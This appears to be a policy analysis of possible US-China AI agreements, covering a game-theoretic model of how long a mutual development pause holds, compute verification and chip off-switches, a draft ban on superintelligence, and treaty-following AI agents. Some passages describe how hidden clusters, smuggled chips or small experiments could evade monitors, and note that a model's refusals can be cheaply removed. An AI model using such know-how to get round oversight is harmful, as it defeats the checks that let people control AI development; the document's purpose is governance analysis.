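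Supporters of a treaty can argue that a leader gets the best terms while it is ahead. If the United States doubts that its lead will last, it could try to lock in a favourable balance now, as it did with Japan in 1922. But China has refused to discuss nuclear limits that would leave it permanently behind, and if it expects to close the gap in AI, it does better by waiting. A more modest agreement might suit both countries. Daley suggests that they declare their largest training runs and let each other monitor them. Each could then keep developing AI with less fear of a surprise. A treaty might also reduce the risk of a preventive attack. Patell and Guest consider that worth some concessions, because even a war the United States won would be extremely damaging.

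R Street replies that any limit on American companies would let others catch up. How fast they could do so is uncertain, and today's gap is a poor guide. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI ability into what it produces itself and what it takes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. If they could advance at only half their present speed on their own, they would need fourteen months to close a seven-month gap while American companies stood still. If they copy less than American officials believe, they would catch up sooner, and R Street's objection would be harder to answer.

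## How long could a mutual pause in AI development hold?

If only American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would eventually catch up. If both countries stopped, the gap could stay as it was, but each would have to know that the other had stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models such a pause and finds that it gets harder to police each month because both countries keep installing chips. In the main example, the two governments are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring after about 19 months. The mechanism is more convincing than the 19-month estimate, which depends on numbers Gan chose for illustration.

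### A leader, a follower and a halt

In Gan's model, the leader has just built an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind. It does its own research, which speeds up as it gains compute and better models, and it absorbs knowledge from the leader, a process Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps most when the follower is far behind.

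If the leader halts, the follower slows as it catches up, because 81 per cent of its progress initially comes from diffusion, which shrinks as the gap closes. Suppose the follower is six units behind and starts out advancing one unit a month, 0.8 from the leader's ideas and 0.2 from its own research. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 0.4 units a month. The first three units take just under four months and the last three more than eight, so the follower needs 12 months to close a gap that would take six at its starting pace.

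The 12 months is an input to the model. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent.

In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80 per cent in a race to 27 per cent with a 12-month pause and 2.3 per cent with a 36-month pause. These figures assume that full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk, which is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without the second assumption, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent.

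### Why the response window shrinks

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even during the pause, and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after one year would therefore do its own research twice as fast as at the start of the pause, and after two years four times as fast. Diffusion does not speed up with compute, so the catch-up time falls proportionally less than research time does, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

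Gan measures the response window from the moment the cheating begins, so the time the leader takes to detect it uses up part of the window. Monitors who need ten months to discover a secret programme would find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

During a mutual pause, the balance of power can shift without either country breaking the rules. The visible gap between their models stays the same, but the country that is behind would need less and less time to close it. Something similar happened in the 1920s, when Germany's army stayed small but its secret work in the Soviet Union shortened the time it would need to rearm.

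### What each government would pay for monitoring

Gan gives both countries the same set of payoffs. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, before paying for monitoring, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while its rival, which is still pausing, gets 0.6. If monitors discover the cheating in time, the rival restarts its programme and both countries race again.

A country tempted to cheat therefore compares a guaranteed 2.5 with a gamble that yields 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if monitors catch it in time. On average, it gains nothing from the gamble if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent. Findings arrive at random at a rate of *m* per month, so the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). That chance reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383, so if the window halves, *m* must double to keep the chance the same.

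Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Pausing is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable window is then 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff left (racing gives 1.0) |
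|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In month 24 monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

A 32 per cent chance of detection is a low standard. It deters a government that weighs the gamble exactly as Gan assumes, but one that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring from the first day, a secret programme would have about an even chance of going undetected for long enough to succeed. A real government would probably want a better chance of catching a cheat before it halted its own programme.

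### How much does the date depend on the assumptions?

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's share of control is 60 per cent instead of 50 | 2.9 |
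| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, which raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6 and leaves the payoff from cheating unchanged. The shortest workable window then falls to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the pause hold until month 31.8. The example stops there because the planned pause lasts only 36 months, so after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. For the same reason, a pause planned to last less than 12 months would keep this leader ahead even if nobody detected the cheating.

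A larger American lead would have two opposite effects. The follower would need longer to catch up, but it might also expect a smaller share of control, which would give it more reason to cheat. The model does not combine the two effects, so it cannot show which would be stronger.

Gan's values for survival and control are not based on evidence. The game also assumes milder risks than the simulations do. When Gan uses the simulated risks, racing is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart development in response to a breakout. The threat to restart becomes believable only after safety research has made a race less deadly, and the pause holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost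 at once.

Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main example, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would fall behind a cheating follower but still reach the final milestone first, because the leader's research is much faster. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it right away, which would be difficult against a country with nuclear weapons.

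### What if the two countries are closer to equal?

If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could begin, but Gan's formula implies that it would last only about five months.

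If the two countries were also equal in ability, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead immediately. A pause could then work only if the cheater needed a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. The pause would hold until month 12.4 if that lead were equivalent to 12 months of full-speed progress, but it would never hold if six months were enough.

China is between Gan's weak follower and an equal of the United States. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. The follower in the main example does its own research at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which is what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, a ratio of about seven to one, so China's own research would run at about 37 per cent of the American speed.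 Gan's results for followers at 27 and 42 per cent of the leader's speed are 8.0 and 2.5 months.

A pause between the United States and China might therefore last well under a year at the assumed cost of monitoring. The national shares are only a rough guide, because they count chips spread across many companies, and a secret programme could probably use only some of them.

### How fast is compute growing?

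Compute probably grows more slowly than Gan assumes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every 8.7 months. In Gan's results, lengthening the doubling time from three months to six moves the last workable date from month 10.9 to month 18.9. Extrapolating linearly to 8.7 months puts that date at about month 26. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a doubling time of nine months, but for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not the total installed.

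But raw computing power may be the wrong measure. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. If agents do most of the research in a secret programme, Gan's assumption is about right. Both of Epoch's figures cover the whole world, but the American response window depends on how fast compute grows in China.

If a treaty stopped installed compute from growing, the window would stop shrinking. The follower's own research would not speed up during the pause, so its catch-up time would stay at 12 months or more. This would matter greatly for a proposal like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests limits on making and buying AI hardware to gain time, but warns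 that they would be costly.

The chips used for AI research also serve ordinary customers, so a cap on compute would restrict everyday uses as well as research. Very large data centres take about two years to build, so compute would keep growing long after the signing unless the treaty also stopped construction already under way. A cap at current levels would also lock in the American advantage in compute, and China might object, as Japan objected to the naval ratio.

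Hidden chip purchases would also make a pause harder to sustain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale chip smuggling.

### How could monitors check a pause?

In Gan's model, monitoring is a single number, with no account of what the monitors do. Baker and colleagues describe the work in detail. Each country would declare its large groups of AI chips and what it used them for. Monitors would then have to establish four things:

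- The chips really did the work the country declared.
- That work complied with the agreement.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- The country had no large hidden data centres.

A country that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these four checks, so strength in the other three would not make up for a weak one.

Monitors could repeat part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. They could also use power meters to estimate the chips' total computation and compare it with the declared amount. Security features inside the chips could record their activity, and devices attached to the network could copy the data passing between them. Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff could help with all four checks.

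The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but a government might be able to hide a programme run by a few loyal employees. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper, proposes equipment that countries could quickly add to existing data centres.

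These methods are designed to detect work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Smaller experiments could escape detection and might produce better algorithms that speed up a later breakout. Gan's model assumes all research on more capable systems stops. Baker and colleagues think no agreement could enforce a fixed limit on AI ability forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

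Gan also assumes that every finding of cheating is true and public. Real evidence would often be ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues suggest responses ranging from asking for clarification to demanding a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned, all of which would take time. The United States took about five years to confront Russia over its tests of the 9M729 missile. In Gan's main example, even a two-month delay in responding ends the pause eight months earlier.

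### The secrets that monitoring reveals

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it reveals. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, lists this trade-off between transparency and security among the challenges of checking compliance with AI agreements.

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's warning about inspections to AI. Monitors who check a data centre may also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

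Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. AI that helps monitors detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from reports that seem harmless. For example, a series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when analysts combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power use. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems might learn from data it hands over today.

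Daley's third warning is that technology cannot settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

These problems can make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley suggests monitoring systems that let the inspected country verify what information the systems collect, keep and pass on. He also wants the two countries to test such systems together before their negotiating positions harden. He expects these measures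 to slow the cycle but not to end it.

Gan's result depends heavily on leaving out the value of secrets lost through monitoring. In the main example, the countries could not agree on a pause if monitoring cost about 74 per cent more than Gan assumes. Lost secrets could easily be worth that extra amount to a government that runs military and commercial AI in the same data centres. The problem would also grow during the pause, because by month 18 the countries would need about 1.7 times as much monitoring as at the start. Both countries have to consent, so the pause would last only as long as the one with more to hide accepted it.

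## Which treaty terms could survive a large AI lead?

A pause that depends on monitoring ends when either country stops admitting the monitors. Researchers have proposed other terms that might last longer, and most of them address a way older treaties failed. All of these terms would be hardest to sustain if one country, probably the United States, were so far ahead that it gained little from the treaty.

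Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model a country deciding whether to break an AI agreement and race. They assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and that breaking the agreement first gives a country at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. Under these assumptions, even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing could keep both countries in the agreement.

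That result holds only if neither country is far ahead. If winning is worth 1.5 and losing and catastrophe are both worth zero, a country with a 75 per cent chance of winning values the gamble at 1.125, before counting the risk of catastrophe. Staying is worth 1, so a risk of about 11 per cent cancels the gain. For a leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning, the gamble is worth 1.425, and the risk would have to be about 30 per cent to cancel the gain.

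### Duration and exit

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the compute used to train any one AI system. The agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap for two years or drop it.

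Finke postpones the conditions for relaxing the cap because nobody can yet write good ones. A date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. The number of AI accidents would be more relevant, but a state that wanted to keep the cap could cause some. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties first agreed on research and two years later on binding limits. In Finke's version, the limits apply from the start, and the parties agree later on how to relax them.

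A party could also leave early, on four months' notice, by citing extraordinary events. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and the fastest frontier data centre to be completed took about four. A party that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free of the cap by the time the outsider could start training.

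A fixed term avoids one problem of the ABM Treaty, whose limits had no end date and outlasted the rivalry that produced them. But Finke chose the four-month notice period with an outsider in mind. A departing member would already have its data centres and could start a huge training run the day after it left. If it was seven months ahead, the other members could not catch up during the notice period.

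The planned expiry has a similar weakness. Finke notes that developers who expected the cap to end would use the last years to prepare, as the Japanese navy did with the ships it planned to complete in 1937. A country that had gained a lead during the five years could also refuse the extension.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty could reach the AI frontier, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty allowed countries to withdraw after a minimum term, so it supports setting a minimum term more than it supports omitting the clause.

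### Scheduled revision

A cap on training compute needs regular revision even if the balance of power is steady, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at an unchanged cap could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute when the cap was set.

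The draft provides for a review conference every three years. Since that is slow for AI, it also lets the head of a technical body change the limits immediately when delay would be dangerous. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

Revising treaties has sometimes worked, as when Turkey won the right to fortify the Straits in 1936. But the revised CFE Treaty never came into force, and Leeds and Savun found no clear sign that shifts in power lead allies to renegotiate. A declining state may also resist revision because it fears further demands.

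If talks to revise the cap fail and the old cap stays in force, a country that has outgrown it will want to leave the treaty. If the cap lapses instead, that country only has to wait for the talks to fail. The parties could avoid some of these talks by agreeing in advance on a formula, such as one that lowers the cap as training methods improve. The formula would adjust the cap for steady technical progress, but it would not give the leading country a reason to keep accepting the cap.

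### Chips that enforce the rules

A state can refuse to admit inspectors, as Russia did under New START in 2022. Aarne and Petrie point out that if an AI agreement relied only on inspections, a country could likewise stop them and break its commitments at any time.

One proposal is to add a security processor to each AI chip and seal both in a tamper-resistant case. In the simpler version, the processor keeps reliable records of the chip's work. In the stronger version, it also blocks forbidden work, and it accepts new rules only if all the member governments, or a large majority, have signed them with cryptographic keys. A government could then escape the rules only by breaking the security or by making unrestricted chips, which would take long enough for the others to react. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents the device as a substitute for a neutral referee,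 which the great powers would struggle to find.

The processor could also work as an off-switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip, each of which stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence. In a milder design, an unlicensed chip runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance.

If every government has to sign the licences, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by refusing, which would give a country that had fallen behind real leverage over the leader. If one signature is enough, the governments can disable a chip only if they all refuse to sign. That protects everyone from blackmail, but a leader could keep its chips running by signing its own licences.

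Rival governments would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two processors, one built by each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart some finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been doctored and inspectors tested one in every thousand of all devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one.

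Aarne and Petrie themselves make the best argument against binding hardware. One country might secretly find a flaw that freed its own chips while its rival's chips stayed restricted. It could then refuse to sign any change that would release the rival's chips. Under an inspection-only agreement, the rival could respond as soon as it discovered the cheating. They therefore think inspection would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they find implausible at present.

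This reasoning assumes that the victim can respond effectively. A follower seven months behind gains little from being free to race a leader that has just left the agreement. As the gap grows, binding hardware therefore looks more useful to the follower and less attractive to the leader.

### A ban led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The draft also bans research towards superintelligence, since better methods could make up for limited compute.

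Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the upper limit. If monitors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

The register is meant to fix a failure of the Versailles inspections, which began without a count of Germany's weapons. But small clusters are hard to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed agreements and conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, over 600 times the draft's threshold. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but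 they don't always know where those chips are.

A more serious weakness is the draft's governing council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. Both must agree before the council can act, including to inspect a suspicious site or declare that a country has broken the rules. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The draft does encourage both countries to keep spying on each other, so one might still discover the other's violation.

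The draft allows force against a proven violation if sanctions and diplomacy fail. A member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of any country that was trying to build superintelligence, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a similar attack on China or the United States could start a nuclear war.

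The exit terms raise the same difficulty. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. This would prevent a repeat of June 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty and began building missile silos within days. But it is hard to see who could make the United States comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may not accept the plan today, and that the United States would have to give up its lead. They think the danger of extinction justifies giving it up, so the draft depends on both governments coming to share that view.

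### Countries outside the agreement

The members of the INF Treaty had little to offer China for joining, but an AI agreement would have more to offer. Under the draft, members may buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while outsiders normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would place restrictions on selling the best chips to countries that do not accept international safeguards.

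This could work because so few companies make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan's political status would complicate membership, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT.

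The inducement would weaken if more countries learned to make advanced chips, or if useful AI needed fewer of them. It also depends on the United States and China both refusing to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. If either left, it could supply those countries and recruit them as allies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped development without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years.

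### A share of the gains

The leading country could also offer the trailing one something in return for accepting the gap. In 1922, Japan got a freeze on Pacific bases, which offset much of the disadvantage of its smaller fleet.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) discusses agreements in which leading states promise others a share of AI's future benefits, and names enforcing those promises as one of the main obstacles. This is Powell's commitment problem, since the follower gives up its chance to race now and the leader shares the benefits later.

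The leader could provide some of the benefits it promises in a form it cannot take back. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing copies of the leader's best models on secure chips in the other country. The leader could not withdraw the copies, and the other country could use them privately but could not extract the underlying files or remove the safeguards.

But a country that receives a copy of today's model might not get next year's. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule that would stop a new model from running until its developer had shared it, but they think this would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party to hold the model. Equal access would not produce equal power, because the country with more chips could run many more copies. And if the shared models were useful for designing weapons, the leader would be helping its rival arm itself. Medicines and other civilian products would be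 safer to share, but they would do less to reassure a rival that feared for its survival.

### Promises of restraint

The leader might instead keep its lead and promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable and identify two problems.

The power-shift problem is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today might not matter to a country with overwhelming power. Voters and allies can punish a president for breaking a promise, but a country that no longer needed allies could ignore its allies' anger. A large fine might look trivial after years of AI-driven growth.

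The second, the type-shift problem, is that intentions can change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious once domination looks possible. President Bush's limited aim for missile defence, for example, did not bind President Trump.

One response is to tie the government's hands by arranging a penalty that it suffers only if it breaks its promise. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive leader keeps the promise only if this penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. Sacrifices made in advance do not help. A leader planning to dominate its rivals would make them too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack in the meantime.

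The penalty for breaking a treaty could be the loss of a deposit. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the treaty. The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination. The United States might also be able to take it back by force, but it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

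Congress could also tighten its control over the use of force. Patell and Guest warn that older wording might not cover an attack carried out by AI. One bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An automated first strike might meet neither condition.

A stronger approach would remove the option to attack. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The United States might build only AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or that always refuse to. Or it might limit itself to weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. A rival that could verify these limits would no longer need to fear American intentions.

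No one can yet build AI systems that refuse so reliably, and a rival could not easily check that the United States had no systems that would comply. The guarantee would also have to cover any AI system that helped build the next one. General research would remain a gap, because an AI system good at physics or biology may lead people to new weapons without designing one itself.

Patell and Guest find that American promises are hardest to make credible when a decisive American lead is certain, because the rival's safety then depends entirely on American intentions. Suppose a rival would attack if it thought the chance of being dominated was above 30 per cent. It sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, so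 the rival waits. If the first two become certain, the chance rises to 50 per cent. To prevent an attack, American promises would then have to reduce it to 30 per cent or less, whereas no promises were needed before. The promises would also have to hold for longer if the rival no longer expected to catch up.

### AI systems that obey treaties

As governments hand more work to AI agents, they could build the agents to respect their treaties. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose treaty-following AI, which would carry out a government's instructions unless they broke a specified treaty. Before acting, an agent would reason about whether the treaty allowed the action. If other countries could verify that a government's agents worked this way, they might need less intrusive monitoring of what the agents did.

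The idea could partly make up for the lack of an outside enforcer. A government that ran its armed forces and weapons research largely through such agents would find it harder to order a violation. German officers, by contrast, could rely on willing subordinates during the secret rearmament of the 1920s.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the proposal assumes an AI system can judge whether its own actions are legal. People struggle to do this too, and a government could train its agents on a convenient reading of a treaty, like the one President Reagan's lawyers gave the ABM Treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaties for AI agents could include special rules of interpretation and a body to settle disputes.

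But a country that wanted to break the treaty could also retrain its agents or use different ones. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's files can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. Treaty-following agents would therefore mainly prevent accidental violations and violations that officials order without the government's approval. To restrain the government itself, the agents would have to run on hardware that it could not change on its own.

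### Which terms have to come first?

Terms that take power away from the leader have to be in place before the lead appears, because a country already far ahead has little reason to grant them. These terms include shared control of chips, deposits held abroad and any veto for the trailing country. Aarne and Petrie think countries that are falling behind may do best to bargain early, while they still have military and economic influence. They expect a leader to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten other countries' security. They warn that rivals who accept this promise and wait may be hopelessly behind when an unforeseen weapon appears.

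The parties also have to agree in advance on what happens if revision talks fail, because each side will later know which outcome favours it. The same is true of payments to the follower that depend on secure chips.

The parties could settle other matters after one side had gained a lead, if these still served the leader's own interests. The leader might share medicines, exchange warnings about dangerous AI behaviour, or agree on safety tests for raising the cap, as Finke proposes. It could also promise further restraint, but a rival would find this easier to believe if Congress had changed the law or the chips had been sent abroad while the outcome was still in doubt.

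The most binding terms take the longest to prepare. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that chips that run only pre-approved work are two to five years away. Governments would then have to replace existing chips or add the new security to them. Scher and colleagues think adding it could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Chip tracking can start now and would be useful under almost any of these agreements. Starting early would also reduce the number of untracked chips that inspectors may later have to find.
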